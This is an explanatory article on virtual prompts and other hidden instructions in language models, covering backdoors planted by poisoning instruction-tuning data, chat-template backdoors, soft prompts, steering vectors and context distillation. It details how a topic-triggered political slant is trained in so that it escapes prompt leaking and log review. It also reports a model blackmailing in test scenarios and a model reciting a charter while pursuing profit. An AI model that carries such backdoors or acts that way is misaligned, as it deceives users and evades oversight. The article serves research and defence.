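# Virtual prompts and other implicit instructions that steer language models

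## What is a virtual prompt, and where else can an unseen instruction sit?

A virtual prompt is an instruction that a language model follows because of its training, even though the instruction appears nowhere in the text it receives. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*. In their example, a user types "Analyze Joe Biden's health care plan," and the model answers as if the request had continued with "Describe Joe Biden negatively." It grants that the plan is ambitious but faults it for lacking detail. When the user asks about Donald Trump's health care plan instead, the same model gives an ordinary summary. The slanted answer is fluent and plausible, and a user who searched the conversation for an added instruction would not find one.

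A prompt is the text a model receives before it answers, and the user usually writes only part of it. The model's developer, or the operator who offers it as a service, begins every conversation with a system prompt, which users do not normally see. An assistant with a memory may add notes from earlier conversations. Instructions that the model reads and the user does not are hidden written instructions. Software cuts the whole prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a list of numbers, or vector, for each one. These vectors then pass through many layers of arithmetic. The weights, often billions of numbers, determine what that arithmetic does. They are set during training and stay fixed while the model answers, so a change to them affects every conversation. The intermediate results of the arithmetic, called activations, exist only for the text being processed.

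Developers first train a model on a very large body of text and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In instruction tuning, the examples are pairs of an instruction and a good response, which teach the model to do as asked. Alpaca, the model in which Yan and colleagues planted their virtual prompts, learned from 52,000 such pairs. Fine-tuning all the weights of a large model takes a lot of computing power, so many developers use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone. Developers often take their examples from outside parties, which makes them vulnerable to data poisoning, where someone adds examples to plant unwanted behaviour.

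Yan and colleagues define the planted behaviour by a comparison. Let *x* be the user's instruction, *p* the virtual prompt, and *X*ₜ the trigger scenario, which is the set of instructions for which the virtual prompt should take effect. If *x* ⊕ *p* stands for the instruction joined with the virtual prompt, a model *M* that carries the virtual prompt should behave like this:

$$M(x) = \begin{cases} \text{response to } x \oplus p, & \text{if } x \in X_t \\ \text{response to } x, & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

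The attacker describes the trigger scenario in words ("discussing Joe Biden") because nobody can list every request that touches on him, and the model has to learn from examples which requests count. A trigger scenario can also be a type of task, such as writing Python code. The virtual prompt can be anything one can ask of a model in a sentence. Earlier work on planted behaviour in text generators mostly aimed to cause one specific failure at a time, for instance a mistranslation.

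The formula specifies only behaviour. A model can satisfy it without containing the sentence *p* in any recoverable form, and real models satisfy it to varying degrees. To judge how well a model does, Yan and colleagues put the sentence directly into the prompt of a stronger model and used the result as the upper limit. The definition does not require bad intent. They also describe a virtual prompt that makes a model reason step by step on reasoning tasks.

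In computer security terms, this is a backdoor, meaning planted behaviour that appears only under a chosen condition. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) recounts that backdoors in language software traditionally made a classifier give a wrong label when certain rare tokens appeared. Somebody has to put those tokens into the input, whereas ordinary users bring up a topic themselves. Yan and colleagues concede that "targeted poisoning attack" would be the stricter name, since their trigger is the meaning of the request. The name "backdoor" has stuck, though, and Das and colleagues treat virtual prompts as the leading example of a backdoor that responds to meaning.

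### Text, vectors, activations and weights

A model can be trained to act on an instruction that its user cannot see. The instruction can also be placed in the text, among the vectors that represent the text, or in the activations, and the choice among these methods affects who could discover it.

| Where the instruction sits | Who can read it | How long it lasts | Cost per query | Who can remove it |
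|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text (system prompt, memory entry, chat template) | The operator, and sometimes a user who gets the model to repeat it | As long as the software keeps inserting it | Grows with the length of the text | Whoever controls the software or file that inserts it |
| Soft prompt or prefix (learned vectors that match no words) | Nobody reliably, though the operator can see the numbers | As long as the operator attaches it | Small, like that of a short text | Whoever runs the model |
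| Steering vector (numbers added to the activations) | Nobody as a sentence; its maker knows what it is for | As long as the operator keeps adding it | Close to nothing | Whoever runs the model |
| Weights (trained-in instruction, including a virtual prompt) | Nobody directly; testers must infer it from behaviour | In every copy of the model, until more training changes it | None | Someone able to retrain the model, or to detach the add-on if LoRA carries it |

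Hidden text is the easiest of these to inspect, because somebody wrote it as a sentence and it can turn up in logs. Users have also coaxed chatbots into reciting their system prompts. *An Early Categorization of Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Rossi, Michel and colleagues, 2024) lists this as "prompt leaking". Yan and colleagues remark that a developer who wanted to sway the public would prefer a virtual prompt, which is trained into the weights, to a written one, since neither prompt leaking nor a review of the logs would expose it.

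A text prompt also takes up space in the model's input and requires computation. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, steered an early assistant at Anthropic with a 4,600-word prompt, which filled more than half of the 8,192 tokens their models could take in at once. Choi, Jo and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt Injection*, measured the added computation on T5, a language model from Google. A fixed prompt of 512 tokens raised the arithmetic per query from 0.7 to 7.2 trillion operations but only about doubled the waiting time, from 0.58 to 1.09 seconds. The paper's headline figure, a 280-fold reduction in computation from dropping the prompt, was extrapolated for a prompt of more than 14,000 tokens because the hardware ran out of memory. Present-day services can store the processed form of a fixed prompt and reuse it, so the difference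 in practice is probably smaller.

An instruction written in text can go unnoticed by the operator as well as the user. A downloaded model usually comes with a chat template, a small program that arranges the system prompt and the user's message in the format the model expects. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, altered such templates to insert an extra instruction when the user's message contained a certain phrase, without changing the model's weights. On average, factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when the phrase appeared, with no measurable loss otherwise. This closely resembles a virtual prompt because it is conditional, invisible in use and part of the downloaded file, but the instruction is real text. Anyone who opens the template can read it, though most developers have little reason to look.

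A soft prompt is part of the model's input, like a written prompt, but it is learned through training. A written prompt can use only the vectors that belong to actual tokens. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) removed that restriction in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*. They froze the model and used training to find the vectors that, when placed ahead of the user's text, made it do a task best. For the largest T5 model, with 11 billion weights, a soft prompt five tokens long contains 20,480 numbers. Soft prompts matched full fine-tuning at that model size on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, but fell short of it on smaller models. They also lengthen the input, and *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, lists the extra processing as a drawback.

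*Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) describes a closely related method, which supplies learned vectors to every layer of the model as well as to its input. The paper compares these vectors to "virtual tokens", but "virtual" can mislead here, because a virtual token is a vector that the model processes and that corresponds to no word, whereas a virtual prompt has a wording but nothing in the input corresponds to it.

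Replacing each vector in a soft prompt with the nearest real token can give a very misleading picture of what the prompt does. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) trained soft prompts for five classification tasks on GPT-2 while pulling the vectors towards 62 irrelevant texts, some of them instructions for other tasks and some random sentences. On four of the five tasks, the nearest tokens matched the irrelevant text at 94% or better, while accuracy dropped by 2% at most. A soft prompt that sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable could therefore look like an instruction to flip the sentiment. Khashabi and colleagues built these prompts to mislead, so the experiment does not show that soft prompts generally do. But Lester and colleagues, who had no such aim, could not interpret most of theirs either.

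A steering vector acts later, while the model is processing the text. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) is an early paper on the method. In the version used in *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), the experimenter records activations for texts that show a trait and for texts that show its opposite, subtracts one average from the other, and adds the difference to the activations when the model runs. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, a public demonstration from 2024, changed the activations of the company's model Claude so that it kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic stressed that it had neither added a system prompt nor fine-tuned the model. Steering can also depend on the request, as in *FleetPilot* (2026), a method for personalising assistants that selects vectors for each query.

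A vector can replace some written instructions better than others. In the experiments of *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), the best steering method produced personas more successfully than a written prompt did on all three models tested. But on IFEval, a benchmark of varied instructions, the simplest methods, which push the activations along a single direction, could not reproduce the effect of some types of instruction at all.

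An instruction trained into a model's weights adds nothing to the input. In *Learning by Distilling Context*, Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) trained task instructions into a model, which then needed 11 times fewer tokens per query than the model that received them in its prompt. However, the training has to be done beforehand and repeated whenever the instruction changes. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) points out that each new persona takes another training run, with new data and care that the model does not lose other abilities, and it describes prompting as still the dominant approach. An unwanted instruction is also harder to remove from the weights than from a prompt. Das and colleagues tested two kinds of defence and found that they either damaged the model's general performance or required a lot of computation.

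### Jailbreaks and injected instructions

Yan and colleagues called their attack virtual prompt injection, a name that can be confused with other attacks known as prompt injection. The term "prompt injection" echoes SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an online form. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and words a request to get past the model's restrictions, for example by presenting it as a bedtime story. In an indirect injection, a third party leaves an instruction in material that the model will read for someone else. Rossi and colleagues give the harmless example of an instruction to a chatbot to reply only in emojis, written in white text on a white web page.

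A virtual prompt harms an unsuspecting user, as the white text does, but the attacker's work is finished before the conversation begins. A filter on incoming text might catch a jailbreak or a planted sentence. It would find nothing to catch here, because the incoming text is only an ordinary question about a health care plan.

Surveys classify the attack differently. Rossi and colleagues count it as a form of indirect injection. Shayegani, Mamun and colleagues (2023), in *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks*, also treat it as prompt injection, but of the "training time" kind. Fogel and colleagues put it among the backdoors that attackers plant through training. Grouping it with backdoors seems the most useful, because defenders would then look for evidence of the attack in the training data and the finished model, where it can be found.

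### Where the idea came from

The technique began as an economy measure. Askell and colleagues wanted the effect of their 4,600-word prompt without its bulk, and in December 2021 they introduced context distillation, which trains a model without a prompt to answer as it does with the prompt. Choi and colleagues put the same aim into a formula in June 2022. Ordinarily a model *f* computes its answer from a fixed prompt *z* and an input *x*, as *f*(*z*, *x*). They looked for a changed model *f*_z that gives the same answer from *x* alone. They also proposed a score for how much of the prompt had got in:

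$$\text{score} = \frac{\max(0,\; S_{\text{trained}} - S_{\text{without}})}{S_{\text{with}} - S_{\text{without}}}$$

Here *S* is performance on the task, measured for the model with the prompt trained into it, the original model without a prompt, and the original model with the prompt written out. A score of 1 means the trained model does as well without the prompt as the original did with it. In September 2022, Snell and colleagues extended the method beyond instructions to worked examples and step-by-step reasoning.

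Choi and colleagues called their benign procedure "Prompt Injection" just before the phrase came to refer to an attack. According to Rossi and colleagues, the company Preamble privately reported the vulnerability to OpenAI in May 2022, and a demonstration that Riley Goodside posted on Twitter that September made it widely known. Choi and colleagues titled the later version of their work *Fixed Input Parameterization for Efficient Prompting*.

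In the same month as Askell and colleagues, the security researchers Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) described, in *Spinning Language Models*, a summarising model whose summaries turn positive whenever an article mentions a chosen name. They observed that tasks such as summarising allow many acceptable answers, so a slanted answer can also be accurate. This "spin" leaves the usual accuracy scores largely intact, whereas an ordinary backdoor produces errors that someone may notice.

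To train such a model, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had to use scores from a second model that rated sentiment. They had no slanted summaries to train on, and they thought it circular to generate them automatically, since that was the goal of the attack. Within two years, instruction-tuned models could write slanted text on request. In *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, Shu and colleagues (2023) gave a capable model an extra instruction, such as to mention a certain brand, then kept its answers and discarded the instruction. They meant the instruction to apply to every request. Yan and colleagues, working at the same time, limited theirs to a trigger scenario and called the missing instruction a virtual prompt.

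Both groups mainly considered an outsider who slips examples into another party's training data. Both also mention that a model's owner could do the same, with one group giving advertising as a purpose and the other giving influence over public opinion. In 2026, Das and colleagues made the owner the main case. Their attacker builds the model, so doesn't need to keep the number of poisoned examples small.

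## How is an instruction moved from the prompt into the model's weights?

Training a model on a prompt's own text, an obvious way to get the prompt into the weights, teaches the wrong thing. A language model learns to predict text like the text it is trained on, so training on the sentence "Answer in German" mainly makes the model more likely to write that sentence. Askell and colleagues illustrated the problem with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model that has the list in its prompt predicts very confidently that 64 comes next. Models that they fine-tuned on the list became very good at counting once a sequence was under way, but never learned to begin at 64.

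Context distillation trains a student model to give the same answers without a prompt that a teacher model gives with it. Suppose the prompt is "Answer in German" and the request is a question about the weather. The teacher receives both and answers in German. The developer then removes the prompt and trains the student to give the German answer to the question alone. After training on enough such pairs across enough subjects, the student answers in German without being told to. In the version that Snell and colleagues describe, the teacher and student start out as the same model, so the student has something to learn only because the teacher's input includes the prompt.

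The developer can choose how much of the prompt to delete. If the student keeps a shortened prompt, training moves only the missing part into the weights. The developer can also remove the intermediate steps from the teacher's answers. For example, Snell and colleagues had a teacher add eight-digit numbers step by step and trained the student to produce the sum directly.

The range of requests matters too, because a single pair may teach the student only one answer. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) consider a prompt internalised only if, across many different requests, the model behaves as though the prompt were present, and they build that requirement into the training objective.

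### What the training minimises

At each step a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training has to bring the student's probabilities close to the teacher's, and the usual measure of the distance between them is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For two sets of probabilities *P* and *Q* over the possible next tokens *w*, it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_w P(w) \ln \frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

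The result is zero when *P* and *Q* agree exactly and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Let *c* be the prompt, *x* a request, *y* the teacher's answer and *y*₍<ₜ₎ the part of the answer before position *t*. Writing *p*₀ for the teacher and *p*_θ for the student with weights θ, context distillation looks for the weights that minimise

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_0(\cdot \mid c, x)} \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

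𝔼 is the average over requests and the teacher's answers to them. Only the teacher is given the prompt *c*, so training can reduce the divergence only by changing the student's weights.

A case with two possible words shows what the measure does. With the prompt "Answer in German", the teacher gives "Ja" a probability of 0.7 and "Yes" 0.3. The student, which has no prompt, gives "Ja" 0.2 and "Yes" 0.8. From teacher to student the divergence is

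$$0.7 \ln\frac{0.7}{0.2} + 0.3 \ln\frac{0.3}{0.8} \approx 0.88 - 0.29 \approx 0.58 \text{ nats}$$

and from student to teacher it is

$$0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.7} + 0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.3} \approx -0.25 + 0.78 \approx 0.53 \text{ nats}$$

Forward KL, measured from teacher to student, weights each word by the probability the teacher gives it, so it mainly penalises the student for giving "Ja" too little probability. Reverse KL, measured from student to teacher, weights each word by the student's probability instead, so it mainly penalises the student for giving "Yes" too much.

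The two results are close here, but they differ more if the student gives "Ja" a probability of 0.99. Forward KL is then 0.78 nats, worse than at the start, because the student gives almost no probability to a word that the teacher uses three times in ten. Reverse KL is only 0.31 nats. Training with forward KL therefore pushes the student to cover every answer the teacher might give, while training with reverse KL can let it concentrate on the teacher's most likely answers and ignore the rest. Both measures would produce the same student if it could match the teacher perfectly, but a student often lacks the capacity for that.

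Storing a probability for each of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens at every position takes a lot of memory, so developers store an approximation. Askell and colleagues kept the probabilities of the teacher's 50 most likely tokens and combined the rest into a 51st category. They ran the teacher, their largest model, over existing text with the prompt in place, rather than having it write answers. Half of the text was general training data, and half was questions and answers from the Stack Exchange websites. They then trained models of every size to match the stored probabilities.

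Many developers discard the probabilities and train the student on the teacher's text alone. They minimise the cross-entropy, which equals the forward KL plus a term for the teacher's uncertainty. In the example, the cross-entropy is 1.19 nats, of which 0.58 is the forward KL and 0.61 is the teacher's uncertainty. The student cannot change the teacher's uncertainty, so training on the text moves the student in the same direction, on average, as training on the full probabilities would, though Snell and colleagues warn that the signal is noisier.

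The transfer is usually incomplete. Snell and colleagues tested it on ten language tasks, scoring answers by their overlap with reference answers. The student scored 9.0 before training and 34.7 afterwards, while the teacher, which had the instructions in its prompt, scored 43.4. By Choi and colleagues' formula, training moved about three quarters of the prompt's effect into the weights. Askell and colleagues found a smaller loss. Contractors who compared answers preferred the model with the written prompt over the distilled one about 53% of the time, which Askell and colleagues treat as weak evidence that distillation made the answers worse.

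Anthropic has since used the text-only version to train its Claude models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from taking unethical actions, such as blackmail, in fictional test scenarios, which it did in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 conversations in which a model behaved properly in similar scenarios lowered the rate only to 15%. The researchers then generated such conversations with an extra passage in the system prompt, such as one urging the model to be open and oppose deception, and removed the passage before training. With the best passage, the rate fell to about 3%. Both sets of conversations showed the right action, so the improvement must have come from something else that the passage changed in the answers, which Kutasov and colleagues identify as fuller reasoning about ethics.

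### Confining the instruction to a trigger scenario

Ordinary context distillation applies one prompt to every request. A virtual prompt needs a condition, which can be added by letting the teacher's prompt depend on the request:

$$c(x) = \begin{cases} p, & \text{if } x \in X_t \\ \text{nothing}, & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A student that matches this teacher behaves as the definition of a virtual prompt requires. Yan and colleagues structured their data this way, though they do not present their method in these terms. They collected varied requests that fit the trigger scenario, most conveniently by having a language model write them. A teacher model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, answered each request with the virtual prompt attached. They then paired the slanted answers with the original requests, without the virtual prompt. In the main experiments, they replaced 520 of Alpaca's 52,000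 examples with these pairs, a poisoning rate of 1%.

The remaining examples cover the "otherwise" case. Alpaca's original data also came from text-davinci-003, so the same teacher wrote both kinds of answer, with the virtual prompt for the poisoned examples and without it for the rest. The poisoned pairs don't state the virtual prompt or describe the trigger scenario, so the student has to learn both from how the answers on one subject differ from the answers on everything else.

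AutoPoison, the method in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, follows the same steps without the condition, using requests drawn at random from an existing dataset. Having a model write the answers makes them less conspicuous. In a test where the answers had to mention McDonald's, they were more natural, as measured by a language model, than answers into which the researchers had just inserted the phrase "at McDonald's".

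Yan and colleagues compared the two constructions at the same poisoning rate, using an instruction to be subtly more negative about Joe Biden. Alpaca answered 44.5% of test requests about him negatively after training on their data, compared with 10.5% after training on AutoPoison's random requests. Few random requests concern Biden, so the instruction does not apply to most of those examples. A control model trained on the same Biden requests with ordinary answers was negative 0.5% of the time, so the slant came from the answers and not from training on more requests about Biden.

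How precisely a model learns when to apply an instruction depends on which contrasting examples the developer includes in training. Snell and colleagues trained a student model to perform four classification tasks, each identified by a number instead of instructions, then reassigned the numbers and trained it again. When each kind of input appeared in training with only one number, the student could ignore the number and recognise the task from the input. It got 68% right when given the correct number, but still did the same task 61% of the time when given a wrong one. When every kind of input appeared with every number, the figures were 70% and 16%.

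The link between the kind of input and the instruction was a fault in Snell and colleagues' training data, but someone planting a virtual prompt wants that link, because the subject of a request has to trigger the instruction in place of a code number. The same experiment also shows how a model can learn to apply an instruction too broadly. If the training data contained slanted answers about Biden and no ordinary answers about other politicians, a student might learn to be negative about politicians in general. Yan and colleagues therefore tested their models on requests of the same type about related subjects.

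### Learning from the student's own answers

In the methods described so far, the student learns from text that the teacher or someone else wrote, but in use it has to continue from its own text. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. If the student makes an unusual choice early in an answer, it may reach a point its training never covered, and the errors can build up.

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, remove the mismatch by letting the student write the answers. "On-policy" is a term from reinforcement learning for training on the behaviour of the model being trained. The student answers a request without the prompt. The teacher then receives the prompt, the request and the student's answer, and at each position computes what it would have written next. Training shifts the student towards the teacher's probabilities at those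 positions:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\; \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_0(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here |*y*| is the length of the answer. The main differences from the earlier objective are that the student now generates the answer *y* and the direction of the divergence is reversed. If the student assigns a high probability to a token that the prompted teacher assigns a low probability, training makes the student less likely to produce it.

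Ye and colleagues compared the two methods on system prompts for answering medical questions and for recognising hate speech and similar content. The table shows percentage accuracy on 500 test questions.

| Student and prompt | No prompt | Prompt written out | Older distillation | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
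| Qwen2.5-7B, medical | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, safety | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, safety | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

The on-policy method did better in five of the six comparisons and nearly tied in the sixth. With 500 questions, a gap of one or two points could be chance, so the evidence for an advantage is the consistency of the results and the larger gaps on medical questions.

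More surprisingly, both kinds of distillation did better than the written prompt they were imitating. Ye and colleagues saw the same pattern in experiments with mathematics and simple games, and attribute it to the extra problems the student is trained on. This accuracy therefore measures how well the student performs the task, which is not quite the same as how faithfully it reproduces the prompt's effect.

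The on-policy method also did less damage to other abilities. Using it to distill the safety prompt from a 7-billion-weight model into a 3-billion-weight one kept the student's accuracy on medical questions close to its original level, about 4 points above the result of the older method. Training a student on its own answers is less likely to change how it writes about other subjects.

Distillation can pass on a prompt that the student model could not have used directly. Ye and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model write down general lessons from mathematics problems it had attempted. Putting these notes in smaller models' prompts could lower their accuracy, but the smaller models improved when they were distilled from the larger model with the notes in its prompt.

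The teacher works best if its weights stay fixed. When one continually updated model served as both teacher and student, accuracy on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban was 18.8%, compared with 53.9% with a fixed teacher, and training sometimes broke down altogether. Other researchers have extended the idea beyond prompts. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a general form in which the teacher's extra text may be a worked solution or a report of what went wrong in the student's attempt. *When Context Returns* (2026) examines what happens if someone puts the original prompt back after training.

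### Producing the weight change in one pass

Each method described so far needs a new training run for every prompt. Charakorn and colleagues avoid this with a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs weights for another network. Their hypernetwork, Doc-to-LoRA, processes a text once and produces a LoRA add-on meant to have the same effect as distilling that text into the model.

The language model first processes the text, and the hypernetwork receives the activations from each layer. For each layer it outputs two thin matrices, *A* and *B*. Their product, scaled by a number α, is added to one of the layer's existing weight matrices *W*:

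$$W' = W + \alpha B A$$

Because *A* and *B* are thin, they contain far fewer numbers than *W*. For a long text, the hypernetwork processes one chunk at a time and joins the results into a larger add-on.

Training the hypernetwork is context distillation repeated over a large collection of texts. For each text, the teacher is the language model with the text in its prompt, and the student is the same model with the generated add-on and no text. The training adjusts only the hypernetwork, until its add-ons make the student's probabilities resemble the teacher's. This takes a lot of compute but happens only once. Afterward, generating an add-on for a new text takes less than a second.

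In one test, Charakorn and colleagues hid a four-digit number in a long stretch of filler. They had trained their hypernetwork on texts of at most 256 tokens, but the model with the add-on recalled the number almost perfectly from texts of up to about 40,000 tokens, five times the model's prompt limit. On SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, the model with the add-on reached 82.5% of the score that the model achieved with the passage in its prompt.

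That result seems to depend heavily on the training data, which included SQuAD's own training questions. In *Encode Once, Answer Many*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026) retrained Doc-to-LoRA on general educational web pages and compared it with CLIK, their own hypernetwork, which generates the add-on for all layers jointly. They scored answers to six question sets by F1, which is higher when an answer contains more of the right words and lower when it contains extra ones. Doc-to-LoRA averaged 13.6 and CLIK 30.0, while the model with the document in its prompt averaged about 50.

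Much of the retrained Doc-to-LoRA's shortfall came from answers that were too long. On SQuAD, its answers contained most of the right words, but only a fifth of the words in them were right, although its prompt included an instruction to give only the answer. The generated add-on had apparently weakened the model's ability to follow an instruction in its prompt. Charakorn and colleagues call safety prompts "prime candidates" for the method, but both groups mainly tested whether a model could recall facts from a document. Obeying a rule in every conversation is a different task, which these experiments leave largely untested.

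### Demonstrations and descriptions

All these methods teach the student by demonstration. They train it on answers that carry out the instruction, or correct it towards such answers. The alternative is to train it on text that describes the behaviour, which works under some conditions even though it looks like the mistake at the start of this section.

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, invented seven chatbots and fine-tuned models on descriptions of them. According to one description, a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German, but the training data contained no example of it doing so. The researchers then asked the model to respond as Pangolin to an English question, without mentioning German. To succeed, the model had to answer in German based only on the description it was trained on.

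After training on 300 copies of each description, GPT-3 behaved like the right chatbot in at most 6% of cases, compared with 2% for the untrained model, a difference that Berglund and colleagues attributed to noise. When they replaced the copies with 300 different wordings, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", accuracy rose to 17%. Adding examples of other chatbots' behaviour helped only when the descriptions also varied. A model can memorise a repeated sentence without learning the fact it states, whereas varied wordings have only that fact in common.

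Recalling a description proved much easier than acting on it. Even the smallest models learned to state what each chatbot did, but larger models were better at acting on the description. Doing so was harder still when the model had to combine two facts, such as that a company called Latent had made Pangolin, from one set of documents, and that Pangolin answers in German, from another. In the role of "Latent's AI assistant" or one of its counterparts, the best model responded correctly only 9% of the time.

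Descriptions had a much stronger effect when some other training followed. Berglund and colleagues rewarded a model for positive film reviews and gave a far larger reward for any reply in German. The prompt named the chatbot Pangolin but did not mention the larger reward. A model that had trained on the Pangolin descriptions soon replied in German 88% of the time, while a model trained without them never found the larger reward. Afterwards, the German-speaking model tended to use German even when the prompt named a different chatbot, so the reward had strengthened the behaviour and made it less dependent on the chatbot's name.

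*Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) found something similar with the more capable GPT-4o. The researchers first trained it on descriptions of a chatbot. When they then trained it on examples, it took on more of that chatbot's characteristic behaviour.

Synthetic document fine-tuning makes the paraphrasing trick a general method. A developer writes a short account of the fact or behaviour to teach, and a language model expands it into many varied, invented documents, which might include articles, reports and stories. The developer then trains the target model on these as plain text, as in its original training, rather than as user requests and assistant replies. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that consistency between documents and clear reinforcement of the central claim mattered more than realism. Replacing invented experts and institutions with real ones made little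 difference.

Kutasov and colleagues compared training on documents with training on conversations. They took documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and rewrote them as conversations in which a user asks about Claude's values and Claude replies with the same information. The documents taught the facts better, though the advantage was smaller on open-ended questions about values. The researchers suggest that models usually learn facts from documents, while conversations mostly teach them how an assistant behaves, so a conversation full of unfamiliar claims might teach a model that the assistant makes things up. In their experience, combining documents with demonstrations works best.

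Training on documents can also determine what a model learns from ambiguous demonstrations. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about different specifications of how an assistant should behave, then on identical demonstrations. The models learned different values.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how robust such effects are. Their models had to choose ships for trading runs, either by following a seven-clause charter or by maximising profit. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens, half from documents about dispatchers who follow the charter and half from ordinary text. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated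 the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour profit, the figure dropped to 13%.

GLM-4.5-Air only partly learned the rules that appeared in the charter documents but not in the fine-tuning examples. When the examples demonstrated five of the seven clauses, it followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never seen the documents. Part of this gain depended on demonstrations in the documents themselves, many of which included accounts of dispatchers applying those two clauses. The gain shrank when Baines and colleagues replaced these accounts with general descriptions of the same length.

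These results are a good reason to train in an instruction with demonstrations, even though a description is easier for others to spot in the data. They also show that a model's account of its rules is a poor guide to its behavior. In the ship experiment, the model that had switched to pursuing profit could still recite the charter, and it endorsed it about as often as the model that followed the charter.

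## Why can a change in weights replace words in a prompt?

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks with two main parts each. In the first part, attention, each token takes in information from the tokens before it. The second part, a feed-forward network, takes each token's vector separately, multiplies it by a weight matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The words "Answer in German" in a prompt can therefore influence a later token only by changing what attention passes on to it. If those words were removed, a suitable change to the feed-forward network's first matrix could make up for their absence, and the rest of the network would compute the same result.

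Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that such a change exists and gave a formula for it. For a given token, let *a* be the output of attention without the instruction and *A* the output with it. Both are vectors, so this *A* has nothing to do with the LoRA matrix of the same name. The difference *d* = *A* − *a* is everything the instruction contributes to that token at that point. If *W* is the first matrix of the feed-forward network, the change is

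$$\Delta W = \frac{W d\, a^\top}{|a|^2}$$

where *a*ᵀ is *a* written as a row and |*a*|² is its squared length, which must not be zero. Multiplying Δ*W* by *a* gives *Wd*, because *a*ᵀ*a* cancels the denominator. The changed matrix therefore turns *a* into *Wa* + *Wd*, which equals *WA*, the result with the instruction in place.

Δ*W* is a rank-one matrix, so every column is a multiple of the same vector, *Wd*. A LoRA add-on has the same form when its two matrices are a single column and a single row. Δ*W* has the smallest sum of squared entries of any change to *W* that produces the match, and it has no effect on vectors at right angles to *a*.

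A case with two-number vectors shows the formula at work. Let

$$W = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \quad a = \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}, \quad A = \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

Then *d* is (0, 1), *Wd* is (2, 1) and |*a*|² is 1, so

$$\Delta W = \begin{bmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

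With the instruction, the original matrix gives *WA* = (3, 1). Without it, the changed matrix gives

$$(W + \Delta W)\,a = \begin{bmatrix} 3 & 2 \\ 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

Real blocks need a second correction because a skip connection carries the attention output, which still lacks *d*, around the feed-forward network and adds it to the block's final result. Dherin and colleagues restore *d* by adding it to the bias, a fixed list of numbers that the network adds at the end. If every block receives both corrections, each passes the right vectors to the next, so the match holds through the whole model. They checked this on a ten-layer transformer trained to work out linear functions from examples in its prompt, and the outputs of its blocks agreed to within about a millionth.

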